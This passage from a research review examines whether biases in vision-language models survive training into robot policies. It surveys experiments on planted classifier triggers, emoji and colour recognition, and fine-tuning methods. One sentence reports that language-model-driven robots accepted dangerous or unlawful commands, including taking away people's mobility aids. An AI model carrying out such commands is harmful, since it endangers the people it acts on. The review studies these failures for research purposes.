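Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) raised several of the same concerns about robots that use a language model to make decisions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, they gave language models 16 tasks based on research into how robots interact with people. The tasks included deciding how far to trust a co-worker, how close to stand to someone, whom to rescue first and whom to ask to do the laundry.

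The researchers described each person by a characteristic such as nationality, religion, disability or age. For example, one prompt stated that the robot could stand close, at a moderate distance or far away, and ended with an unfinished sentence about where it would stand when interacting with a German person. The robot's choice was the option that the model considered the most probable continuation:

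choice = the option l with the highest p(l | prompt)

For tasks that involved choosing between two people, the researchers ran each prompt with the people in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so that a preference for whoever came first would not look like discrimination.

The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. As with the doctor's photograph, the prompt gives no evidence for either judgement. Other tasks are less clear-cut, since a rescue robot might have good reason to prioritise a child or a wheelchair user. In a separate safety test, the models accepted dangerous or unlawful commands, including taking away people's mobility aids.

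The robot inherits the model's bias almost automatically in this set-up, because the model's most probable answer is the robot's decision. Whether the same thing would happen on a working robot depends on whether the person's characteristics reach the prompt, perhaps through conversation or a computer vision module, and whether the robot can carry out every option equally well. The planning method that Azeem and colleagues adapted also takes into account how likely each action is to succeed, which could change the choice. The study used no pictures of people, so it is evidence of social bias but not of visual bias.

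### Tests on current models

The closest recent test is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which describes Gemini Robotics-ER, a VLM adapted for robotics that can point to objects in a picture, and Gemini Robotics, a VLA built on it. The developers fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 and Gemini Robotics-ER to reject requests to point that invite assumptions about things a picture doesn't show. This raised the rejection rate from 20% to 96%.

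This is close to the behaviour that Hundt and colleagues wanted, and it suggests that developers can train a VLM to refuse most of these requests. Refusal would be particularly useful in an agent like MOKA, where the point the VLM chooses guides the grasp. But a rejection rate doesn't measure stereotypes. The report does not break the results down by race or gender, or show which people the models pointed to when they complied.

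The developers also don't report this test for the VLA. They write that their robotics models "inherit" Gemini's safety training, but they are referring to its policies on harmful conversation. A VLA responds with movements rather than words, so it would have to learn to keep still when a command has no acceptable answer. Training a VLM to refuse in words might not teach the VLA to do this.

A limited search found no published measurement of social stereotypes in a fine-tuned VLA, but one may exist. It is also unclear whether a backbone's stereotypes would persist through robot training. RT-2 moved a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, which suggests that a VLA can act on what its backbone learned about faces. Researchers could repeat the block experiment with π0.5, ask its original VLM to locate the same faces, and compare how each model's choices change between the "block" and "homemaker"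 prompts.

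## Whether biases survive fine-tuning in image classifiers

Premise (3), that the bias survived further training, is easier to test in image classifiers than in robots, because researchers can introduce a bias during pretraining and check for it after fine-tuning. The main experiments, from 2022 and 2023, suggest that a bias usually persists if the new training data never shows the feature it depends on, and tends to fade if the data contradicts the bias and fine-tuning can change all the network's weights. Most of the networks were small, and later tests on VLMs have given less consistent results.

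### Planting a bias and following it

Salman and colleagues pretrained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after adding a small yellow square to some of the pictures of dogs. They left the labels alone, so the square became a sign that a picture showed a dog. They also pretrained a second copy on the unaltered photographs. Then they fine-tuned both copies on new tasks, such as telling apart types of food or models of car, with training pictures that contained no squares. Finally, they added the square to test pictures and measured how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one:

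attack success rate = P(wrong with the square | right without it)

The second copy is needed because a square can cause errors in any classifier by hiding part of an object. Across the new tasks, the square caused more errors in the classifiers whose pretraining had included it.

The bias persisted whether the researchers trained only the last layer or updated all the weights, but it was weaker in the second case. Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a small network. In other architectures, the bias also persisted when they trained only the last layer, but updating all the weights weakened it more than in ResNet-18.

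The number of dog pictures with squares affected how strongly the original classifier responded to the squares, but had no clear relation to how strongly the fine-tuned classifier responded. If robots behave the same way, the size of a VLM's colour preference may be a poor predictor of the size of the preference in a robot built on it.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding squares evenly across all the classes in the new training data, so that a square no longer predicted anything:

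| New training data | Only the last layer trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | Bias persists | Bias persists, but is weaker |
| Squares spread evenly across classes | Bias persists in part | Bias disappears |

### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

Fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce errors on the new data, and a feature that never appears in that data causes no errors. Salman and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, σ(w·x). For a picture with inputs x and correct label y (0 or 1), one training step of size η is

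w ← w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x

Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its input. If one input records whether there is a yellow square, and no fine-tuning picture has one, that input is always 0 and its weight never changes. For example, if pretraining left a weight of 1 on pointed ears and 2 on the square, fine-tuning might raise the first weight to 3, but the second would still be 2, and a square in a later picture would have its full effect.

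If squares appear equally often in both classes, the same weight raises the scores of many pictures that should score low. Each of these errors pushes the weight back towards zero.

In a deep network, many features share the same weights, so changes made for other reasons can also weaken the response to the square. This probably explains why the bias was weaker when all the weights changed. When only the last layer can change, it may be impossible to remove the square's effect without also losing something useful.

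Biases that nobody planted can also survive fine-tuning. ImageNet classifiers treat a yellow circle as a sign of a tennis ball. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. None of the classes is tennis balls, and none of the pictures contradicted the bias. Adding yellow circles to the test pictures still skewed the classifier's answers heavily, whichever way they had fine-tuned it, but had no such effect on a classifier trained from scratch.

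Contradicting the bias during fine-tuning does not always remove it, however. In another experiment, the pretraining faces included 4,000 old men but 1,000 old women, and the reverse for young people. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on equal numbers of young and old men and women. It remained more sensitive to gender than a classifier with balanced pretraining, even when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

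### Correcting a bias with the new data

Wang and Russakovsky reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pretrained one network to classify faces by gender and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 1,024 faces to recognise 11 other attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men. Pretraining on gender led to more bias than any of the controls did for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

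Classifiers were more likely to inherit bias when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new data, and when gender was easier to recognise than the attribute. Inheritance faded with more data, and the choice of pretrained network no longer affected the bias after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried changing the fine-tuning data. In one experiment they used MoCo, a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, to recognise eye bags. Women made up 20% of the test faces with eye bags, and the researchers varied this percentage in the training data while keeping its size at 1,024:

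| Women among training faces with eye bags | Accuracy (AUC) | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random face with eye bags than to one without. At first, the classifier wrongly labeled men as having eye bags far more often than it did women. Increasing the percentage of women from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of this gap without reducing accuracy. Developers who can't collect new pictures can give more weight to some existing ones. Reweighting was less effective, reducing the gap from 45 points to 17 at the 40% setting.

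The experiment shows that developers can correct much of a bias without changing the backbone. It does not show how much of the original 46 points MoCo had inherited, because the fine-tuning data itself linked eye bags with men, and weakening that link would probably reduce the bias of any network.

Wang and Russakovsky also ran an experiment closer to the problem of grey objects. They treated pairs of attributes, such as blond and brown hair, as two varieties of one category, and pretrained networks on only one variety. After fine-tuning, these networks did worse on the other variety than networks pretrained on it. The researchers then started with fine-tuning data in which the variety missing from pretraining was 10% of the category's examples. Raising this share to 30% made up for the missing pretraining in 6 of 12 pairs with 128 fine-tuning pictures, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

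Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the biases Salman and colleagues studied often persisted even when all the weights could change. The content of the fine-tuning data probably matters at least as much. The face images Wang and Russakovsky used included both men and women, so training could correct a reliance on gender, whereas nothing in CIFAR-10 trained the classifier to stop responding to yellow circles.

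### Retention differs between networks

In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) compared six pretrained networks. They measured how similar each network's features were for pairs of image groups, such as cars alone and cars with a woman. Their bias transfer score is the rank correlation between these similarities before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means the pairs kept the same order, and a score near 0 means the old order does not predict the new one. They fine-tuned each network on COCO, which has over 200,000 photographs, and on Open Images, which has over 9 million.

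| Network | Pretraining images | Score, COCO | Score, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1 million, labelled | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 1 million, labelled | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT | 20 million, labelled | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR | 1 million, unlabelled | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo | 1 million, unlabelled | 0.37 | 0.27 |

CLIP, the most relevant of the six networks to robots, kept much of its original order. Five of the six kept less of theirs after fine-tuning on Open Images than after fine-tuning on the other dataset. Ranjit and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of Open Images, although they also used different test pictures for the two datasets.

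The scores are imprecise because each is based on few pairs, which the published p-values imply is only nine for COCO and twelve for Open Images. A high score doesn't prove that a bias came from pretraining, since the fine-tuning photographs may contain the same associations, as the biographies did in Steed and colleagues' experiment with language models.

A rank correlation also may not reflect changes in the strength of an association. After fine-tuning on Open Images, CLIP's association of men with surfboards and women with fashion fell from 1.03 to 0.58 on the researchers' scale, while BiT's rose from 0.74 to 1.04. ResNet50 and SimCLR acquired a significant association of men with cars.

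In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) studied position bias, which is how much a classifier relies on where things are in the picture. They found that fine-tuned networks had slightly less of it than networks trained from scratch on the same data, but they trained each network only once, so the difference may be noise. The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning reduced the pretrained network's bias, because the comparison was with training from scratch. It does suggest that a network can acquire a position bias from the fine-tuning data alone.

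### Later tests on vision-language models

Biases carry over most clearly when there is no further training. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how closely CLIP and similar models associated pictures of people with positive or negative words. They also used the same models, unchanged, to retrieve words for pictures and pictures for words. Across 114 analyses, the average correlation between bias in the models' features and bias in the retrieval results was 0.83. A strong correlation is unsurprising because both measures come from the same features, and the researchers accept that it does not fully establish causation.

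The correlation largely disappeared when Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built VLMs around CLIP encoders in *From Global to Local*. They connected ten CLIP models, which had similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, to the same language model, training only a small connector on the same data each time. They compared bias in each CLIP model with bias in the resulting VLM's captions and answers. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

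This was a weak test, because with only ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. Still, it shows that an encoder's biases don't always appear in the finished system, even when the encoder is frozen. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training the connectors to suit the same language model made the connectors' outputs more alike. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after. Small differences related to gender or skin tone could remain even at that level.

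*GenderBias-VL*, a 2024 benchmark, also found that CLIP models were more biased than the VLMs that used them. Freezing the encoder can't preserve or prevent a bias that arises outside it. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) reports that freezing the encoder while training the VLM LLaVA-NeXT had almost no effect on its language bias, which the paper attributes mainly to the training objective.

### What this predicts for robots

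Robot demonstrations often include few colours and camera positions. The classifier results suggest that a backbone's responses to colours and views missing from the demonstrations would partly persist, especially if developers freeze the backbone. A preference for red should mostly fade if the demonstrations show grey and red objects in the same tasks and all the weights can change. Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that even a modest proportion of grey objects could help.

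However, demonstrations that contain only red blocks can also create a colour gap themselves, as they may have done for π0, so we would expect a gap with or without inheritance. *RaVL* (2024) warns that VLMs can similarly learn new spurious correlations when developers fine-tune them on small, specialised datasets.

A robot's outputs are also very different from a classifier's. CIFAR-10 has no "tennis ball" label, so the fine-tuned classifier could no longer give that answer to a yellow circle. It remained sensitive to the circle but made different mistakes. Similarly, a robot could inherit a sensitivity to colour without preferring the same colours. The action layers might turn a strong response to red into a better grasp or a worse one.

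Robot pretraining is also far longer than most of the fine-tuning in these experiments. π0's pretraining probably included many grey objects, which could have weakened a preference for red before the final fine-tuning. But the amount of data matters less than whether it contradicts the preference. If developers keep web data in the training mixture, as they did for RT-2, that data could also reinforce the backbone's original preferences.

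## What robot training keeps and erases from the backbone

No published study seems to have tracked a visual bias from a VLM through robot training, which is the evidence needed for premise (3). Researchers have instead tracked useful knowledge, such as the names of emojis and the meaning of road signs. Applying their results to bias is an inference, because a preference for saturated colours could survive training better or worse than the name of an emoji. The studies suggest that robot training is selective. VLAs lose, or stop using, much of their backbones' knowledge of things that robot data rarely contains, but at least one recognises colours as well as its backbone did. Methods that preserve more of the backbone's knowledge may also preserve more of its biases.

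### Emojis as a tracer

*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests inheritance with emojis, because VLMs know them well and robot data almost never contains them. In its simulated benchmark, GrinningFace, three cards with different emojis lie on a table, and the robot has to pick up a cube and place it on the emoji named in the command. The task extends RT-2's Taylor Swift test and uses many more trials.

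The researchers built their robots on PaliGemma, in the style of π0. They pretrained their baseline for 80,000 updates on 913,000 recorded robot movements from a public collection. They then fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations with one set of 100 emojis and tested it on another 100.

The researchers also checked that the backbone, PaliGemma, knew the emojis. In each check, PaliGemma described three emojis, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the official name of one. The right description was the closest match in 89% of checks with the test emojis. Fewer than 5% of the emoji concepts appeared in the robot data.

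A robot can fail at this task by dropping the cube or by choosing the wrong card, so the researchers split success into two parts:

overall success = execution × recognition

Execution is the share of trials in which the robot puts the cube on any card. Recognition is the share of those trials in which it chooses the right card. Over five rounds of 100 trials with the test emojis, the baseline averaged 93.6% for execution and 45.2% for recognition, for an overall success rate of about 42%. The robot could usually place the cube on a card but chose the wrong one more than half the time, which the overall rate alone would not show.

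Choosing at random would give a recognition rate of 33.3%. The baseline robot scored 11.9 points above that and PaliGemma's descriptions scored 55.7 points above it, so the robot kept roughly a fifth of the backbone's advantage over chance. The estimate is rough because describing an emoji is a different task from placing a cube on it. Some of the 11.9 points may also come from fine-tuning, if the test emojis resembled the ones in the demonstrations.

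A similar split would help in tests of colour bias. If a robot does worse with grey blocks, researchers could record separately whether it reached for the block and whether it kept hold of it, because a preference from the backbone should mostly affect the reaching.

### When the robot lost the emojis

Most of the loss seems to have happened during robot pretraining. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues skipped that stage and fine-tuned PaliGemma directly with LoRA, recognition rose above 90%. Using LoRA on the robot-pretrained baseline improved recognition only slightly. Training just the action expert also helped a little, but the robot then did poorly even with familiar emojis.

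Gentle fine-tuning can therefore do little to restore knowledge that a model has already lost. Developers who download a finished VLA such as π0.5 and freeze its backbone during fine-tuning preserve the features it had after robot pretraining, including any biases it learned from robot data. The original VLM's features may already have been lost during that pretraining.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a real arm with a simpler task, in which the robot had to move its gripper above the named emoji and close it:

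| Training method | Reached any card | Chose the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| "Freezing" | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Co-training | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Discretised actions | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Latent actions | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Choosing at random among three cards would be right about 10 times in 30, and would match or beat the baseline's 11 about 40% of the time. The real-robot test therefore gives no evidence that the baseline could recognize the emojis. The three better methods clearly beat it, but the differences among those three could easily be due to chance.

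"Freezing" is a slightly misleading name here, because the backbone's weights could still change at the end. The researchers kept the backbone out of robot pretraining but then fine-tuned it for the task. On the real arm, this model needed 20,000 fine-tuning updates, while the others had 5,000, because it had never controlled a robot before. In the simulator, it took about 20,000 updates to learn to pick up and place a cube, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the baseline, which had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of movements.

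Lack of practice is only part of the explanation. In another version, the researchers put the model through robot pretraining but trained only the action expert and LoRA's small corrections. Recognition again exceeded 90%, and fine-tuning again took about 20,000 updates. Apparently the backbone has to adapt before a robot can learn new movements quickly. Attention maps support this, since the original VLM's attention was only loosely on the right emoji, while the robot-pretrained model attended more to the gripper, the cube and the cards. The researchers doubt that freezing the backbone would work for more complex skills.

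Co-training improved emoji recognition when the model was asked to name printed emojis on the same kind of table as in the robot's task, but not when it was asked what pictures of plain emoji symbols showed. If the printed emojis included the test emojis, the robot may have learned their names during co-training rather than retained them from the VLM. Either way, the result suggests that co-training on general web data won't necessarily preserve a VLM's knowledge in the scenes where a robot works. It may not preserve the VLM's preferences either.

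Latent actions are codes that summarise a movement at a higher level than motor commands. The researchers trained the model to predict both these codes and the motor commands, so that the backbone would not concentrate on low-level detail. Dividing each part of the movement into 256 discrete steps was meant to do something similar, but it did not help recognition and made the movements worse.

### Colours, signs and symbols

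Emoji names have little to do with colour preferences. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) tested colour more directly, along with seven other kinds of visual knowledge, by comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA is built on. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that matched a command, such as "the blue shape" or "the yield sign". Prismatic was shown the opening image of the same scene and asked whether the named board was there and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

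| Knowledge | Prismatic (VLM) | OpenVLA (robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Direction of arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |

Each scene seems to have had three boards, since there were three possible answers. If so, random choice would score about 33%, and OpenVLA did no better than chance on traffic signs, arrows, weather icons and public information signs. Its small loss on laundry symbols means little, because Prismatic could barely recognize them either.

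Colour is the only category with no loss. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour is useful for control and already appears in robot data, so nothing in training would remove it. This is the best available evidence that something about colour survives robot training, but it concerns matching colour words to objects, not preferring some colours over others. The two models could both average 69% and still do well on different colours.

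OpenVLA may also have relearned colours instead of keeping its backbone's knowledge of them. Training on commands such as "pick up the green cup" teaches a robot colour words whatever its backbone knew. This training could replace the backbone's preferences among colours without changing the average score. Researchers could check this just by breaking down the two models' scores on the existing test by colour.

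These losses seem to conflict with the classifier experiments, in which planted biases often survived because the new data never showed the feature they depended on. Robot data rarely shows weather icons either, yet OpenVLA seems to have lost its knowledge of them. One likely reason is that robot training changes far more weights and lasts far longer. A crude sensitivity to colour might also outlast more elaborate knowledge. A yellow square can disturb a classifier as long as some part of it still responds to yellow, but matching the word "cloudy" to an icon requires many parts of the network to keep working together.

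### Lost or only unused?

A robot may still have information from its backbone even when it fails to act on it. Kachaev and colleagues tested this by freezing OpenVLA's visual features and training a linear classifier on them to sort photographs into 100 categories. The classifier was right 79.88% of the time with features from the robot-pretrained model and 77.48% after further fine-tuning, compared with 1% for random guessing. The features evidently still contained most of the information about ordinary objects, but the researchers did not run the same test on OpenVLA's backbone, Prismatic, so the results do not show how much robot pretraining had already removed.

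A bias could persist in the same hidden way. For example, a backbone's preference for red might stop affecting a VLA's actions but remain in its features. A test of the robot's behaviour would then show no bias, yet later fine-tuning on new tasks might bring it back. Testing the features as well would reveal the remaining preference.

Kachaev and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from fine-tuning. They added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

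total loss = action loss + 0.2 × alignment loss

The alignment loss falls as features in the middle of the backbone become more similar to those of a separate, frozen vision model, called the teacher. With this loss, OpenVLA's score rose from 69% to 82% for colours and from 40% to 48% for shapes, but hardly changed or fell slightly for most of the signs and symbols. Its average success in scenes with altered textures or added image noise rose from 66% to 72%.

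The best teacher, C-RADIOv3, is not part of OpenVLA's backbone. If C-RADIOv3 is biased towards some colours, this method could pass that bias to a robot whose backbone never had it. A developer who then found the same bias in the robot and the teacher would be seeing a bias inherited from the teacher rather than the VLM, so swapping the VLM would not remove it.

### Why the vision encoder has to change

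Freezing the vision encoder throughout robot training would preserve any bias in the features it produces, but the resulting robot usually performs poorly. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang and colleagues turned three VLMs into robot policies in three ways: training all the weights, training everything except the vision encoder, and starting with random weights instead of the VLM's.

| Backbone and benchmark | All weights trained | Vision encoder frozen | Random start |
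|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B, SimplerEnv | 48.00% | 23.95% | 15.75% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, SimplerEnv | 46.75% | 25.50% | 18.20% |
| PaliGemma, SimplerEnv | 55.25% | 13.25% | 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B, Calvin | 3.856 | 2.855 | 1.381 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, Calvin | 4.057 | 2.823 | 1.769 |
| PaliGemma, Calvin | 3.506 | 0.495 | 1.129 |

The SimplerEnv scores are success rates, and the Calvin scores are the average number of tasks the robot completed in a sequence of five. On SimplerEnv, PaliGemma with a frozen encoder did no better than a network with no pretraining, and on Calvin it did worse, even though the encoder contains only about 0.4 billion of the model's 2.9 billion weights. Freezing the word embeddings made little difference to any of the three models.

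Kachaev and colleagues found the same with OpenVLA. With the encoder frozen, OpenVLA succeeded in 1% to 5% of trials on each of 13 tests, compared with 23% to 81% when the encoder could change. The high emoji scores for "freezing" in GrinningFace are consistent with this, because the backbones there still adapted during fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether the encoder had to change only because simulated pictures look different from photographs. Sharper pictures did not help, and their experiment with real photographs suggested that features suited to answering questions are not precise enough for controlling an arm. For example, a robot may have to locate the exact edge of a cup, while a VLM only has to detect that the cup is there.

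Robot training usually alters the encoder that visual biases have to pass through, so a VLA is less certain to inherit them than MOKA is. Inheritance is still possible, because training can make an encoder more precise about edges and positions while leaving its response to colour largely unchanged. In the classifier experiments, updating all the weights weakened planted biases, but removing them generally required data that contradicted them.

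### What a pretrained start contributes

Robots also keep something valuable from their backbones. Compared with the random starts in the table, pretraining raised success on SimplerEnv by about 29 to 41 percentage points and more than doubled the number of completed tasks on Calvin.

The Calvin result is relevant to colour because the robots trained in three scenes and were tested in a fourth, and the scenes differ mainly in the colours of the objects and surroundings. Robots that started from pretrained weights handled the new colours much better than those that started from random weights. This agrees with Morgan and colleagues' finding that π0.5 was less sensitive to visual changes than a policy without a VLM. The size of the benefit is unclear, because robots that started from random weights might also do worse in the scenes they trained in.

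Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, made the same comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | VLM's weights | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 92.4% | 66.6% |
| SimplerEnv | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| RoboCasa | 49.5% | 20.3% |

The robot trained from scratch succeeds in 66.6% of LIBERO-10 trials, so it could serve as a control in research on bias. Robots trained from scratch often fail too often to be used this way. Researchers could recolour the objects in LIBERO-10 and compare the two robots' colour gaps.

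VLMs that score higher on general question-answering tests do not always produce more successful robots. Zhang and colleagues compared nine VLMs' scores on these tests with the success of robots built on them. The correlation was 0.839 on Calvin, −0.358 on SimplerEnv and −0.194 on LIBERO-10. With only nine models, the two negative correlations are compatible with no relationship. Kosmos-2, the smallest VLM at 1.7 billion parameters, produced the most successful robot on SimplerEnv.

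A VLM's overall ability seems to predict a robot's success on Calvin but not on the other two benchmarks. The comparison is approximate, because the scores for PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 come from fewer tests than those for the other models. Still, a colour preference measured by asking the VLM questions may be an equally unreliable guide to the robot's behaviour.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

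Lin and colleagues studied how much of the backbone developers should alter. Before any robot training, they adapted VLMs with questions related to robot tasks, such as where a named object is. They either used LoRA or updated all the weights, then gave every model the same robot training.

After Qwen3-VL-4B was trained with LoRA on questions about locating objects, the robot policy built on it succeeded in 95.6% of trials on LIBERO-10, compared with 92.4% for the original VLM and 90.5% for a version whose training updated all the weights. On RoboCasa, the figures were 50.4%, 49.5% and 45.0%. LoRA also beat full fine-tuning with the other two VLMs tested, although with PaliGemma 2 it often produced a worse robot policy than no adaptation. The fully fine-tuned VLMs learned the questions better but lost more of their general ability.

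They found a smaller difference when they used LoRA for robot pretraining itself. On RoboCasa, the success rate was 54.0% with LoRA and 52.0% with full fine-tuning. Adding question-answering data raised the rate to 53.2% with full fine-tuning but lowered it to 52.4% with LoRA. The researchers suspect that LoRA has too few trainable weights to learn both robot control and question answering. If so, the effect of co-training on a bias may also depend on how much of the network is trained.

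These averages come from three rounds of evaluation, which would not capture variation between training runs, so differences of one or two points are uncertain. Success is also an indirect measure of what a model has kept. A robot could do better with LoRA because the backbone's object recognition survived, whether or not its colour preference changed.

### Changes inside two VLAs

Researchers can also compare a network's internal features before and after robot training. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, did this for π0.5 and OpenVLA at three stages: the original VLM, the robot-pretrained model and the model fine-tuned on LIBERO. They used a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

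CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the features that two versions of a network produce for the same inputs, after subtracting the average. The double bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two versions have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

In π0.5, robot training mostly reorganised the text features. In OpenVLA, it mostly changed the image features and the combined image and text features, while the text features stayed closer to the original. By this measure, π0.5 seems more likely than OpenVLA to have kept its backbone's visual biases.

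However, OpenVLA matched its backbone at recognising colours even though its visual features had changed more than its text features. This is a reason for caution, because a network's visual features can evidently change without making it worse at recognising colours.

CKA could also miss a change in a visual preference. Shi and colleagues averaged the features over the whole image, so the colour of one small block would hardly affect them. CKA also gives most weight to the largest differences between inputs, and a preference could depend on a small one. They warn that CKA does not measure perception or understanding, and that their analysis lacks a comparison with random features.

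Their other experiments show how a visual bias could reach π0.5's actions. When they stopped the action expert from using the image features directly, success fell to between 0% and 4% on four groups of LIBERO tasks. When they blocked the text features instead, success stayed between 96.5% and 99.0% on three of the groups and fell to 39.0% on the fourth, which has longer tasks. The backbone has already combined the command with the image by this stage, so the result does not mean that π0.5 ignores language. But the action expert does depend on the image features, so any colour preference in them could directly affect how the arm moves.

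### Sensitivity to wording

VLAs can also respond unpredictably to the wording of a command. When Shi and colleagues changed the object named in a command from "moka pot" to "frypan", the success rate fell from 75% to 30%. Other changes had little effect, and the robot often carried on with the original task.

A synonym could also make a robot fail. Suppose a robot's demonstrations were always labeled with the word "stove" and a user says "hot plate". If the robot fails, its training may have tied the skill to particular words, or its backbone may never have linked "hot plate" to that kind of stove. Asking the original VLM to point to the "hot plate" in the same scene would help distinguish these explanations.

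Tests for colour bias can mislead when the command names the colour. Told to "pick up the grey block", a robot might fail because its training rarely used the word "grey", even if it sees grey objects well. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same command for every colour, such as "pick up the block", or by repeating the test with several names for each colour.

### Preserving knowledge without preserving bias

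These five studies measure knowledge, features or success, but none measures how much of a backbone's visual bias survives robot training. Methods that preserve the backbone's knowledge may also preserve its bias. LoRA limits how far the weights can move, regardless of what they do, and skipping robot pretraining leaves the backbone's visual preferences unchanged along with its knowledge of emoji names. A method that kept only the useful parts would need some way to distinguish them from the biases.

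More inheritance doesn't necessarily mean more bias in total, because robot data can create biases of its own. Suppose that a backbone alone would produce a colour gap of 10 percentage points, and that narrow robot data alone would produce one of 30. If the robot's gap is a weighted average of the two, and w is the weight on the backbone, then

gap = 10w + 30(1 − w)

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.8 preserves more of the backbone and cuts the gap from 26 points to 14, but the part inherited from the backbone grows from 2 points to 8. If the backbone were strongly biased and the robot data well balanced, preserving more of the backbone would widen the gap instead. These numbers are invented and real biases may not combine so simply, but the better results of pretrained robots in Calvin's recoloured scene fit the case where preserving the backbone reduces bias.

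Co-training may let developers keep the backbone's knowledge more selectively. In GrinningFace, the co-training questions helped only when they matched the robot's surroundings, so developers might choose questions that draw on useful knowledge and contradict unwanted preferences. For instance, they could ask the model to locate mugs and screwdrivers on a table, and make grey objects the right answer as often as red ones. Nobody seems to have tried this on a VLA.

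Researchers could measure how much knowledge and visual bias survive robot training by adding colour to the GrinningFace experiment. They would train robots from one VLM with each method in the real-robot table, then measure how well each robot recognised new emojis and how much better it handled saturated cubes than grey ones. They would also measure this colour gap in the original VLM by asking it to point to the cubes. If the methods that preserved more emoji knowledge also produced robots with colour gaps closer to the VLM's, knowledge and bias would seem to survive together.

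The test would need more trials than the emoji comparison did. With 30 trials per colour group and success near 50%, the standard error of a colour gap is about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 points would take more than 550 trials per group. Zhang and colleagues found that π0's success rate could vary by up to 20% in either direction when they repeated a test from the same starting position. Running that many trials is practical in a simulator, and researchers could then run a smaller set to see whether the largest gaps also appear on a real arm.

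## Biases that arise in robot training

The most serious challenge to premise (4), that nothing else explains the robot's bias, is that robot training can itself create visual biases. Demonstrations often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn to act on the image and ignore the command, which researchers call a vision shortcut. VLAs often take this shortcut, but a few extra demonstrations can make them much less likely to, even when the training starts from the same model. Vision shortcuts explain why a robot picks the wrong object better than they explain why it handles grey objects poorly. They can't explain the biases of MOKA and SimpleAgent, which had no robot training and still did worse on grey blocks.

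### How a policy learns to ignore the command

People usually record robot demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. If every recording with a cabinet in it shows a robot opening the cabinet, the picture alone tells the policy what to do, and the command "open the cabinet" adds nothing. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the effect using Bayes' rule, where v is the image, ℓ the command and a the action:

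π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | v, a) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor, p(a | v), is the vision-only prior, which reflects how common each action was in scenes like this one. The second measures how well the command fits the action. The denominator is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a red cup and a grey cup stand on a table, and that the robot reached for the red one in 95% of the demonstrations. Suppose also that the policy has learned the commands imperfectly. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the command that matches an action and 0.2 to the other one. (All these numbers are invented.) When told to pick up the grey cup, the policy gives the red cup a weight of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and the grey cup a weight of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. It therefore reaches for the grey cup only 17% of the time. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

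| Command | Correct after mostly red demonstrations | Correct after balanced demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the red cup" | 99% | 80% |
| "Pick up the grey cup" | 17% | 80% |

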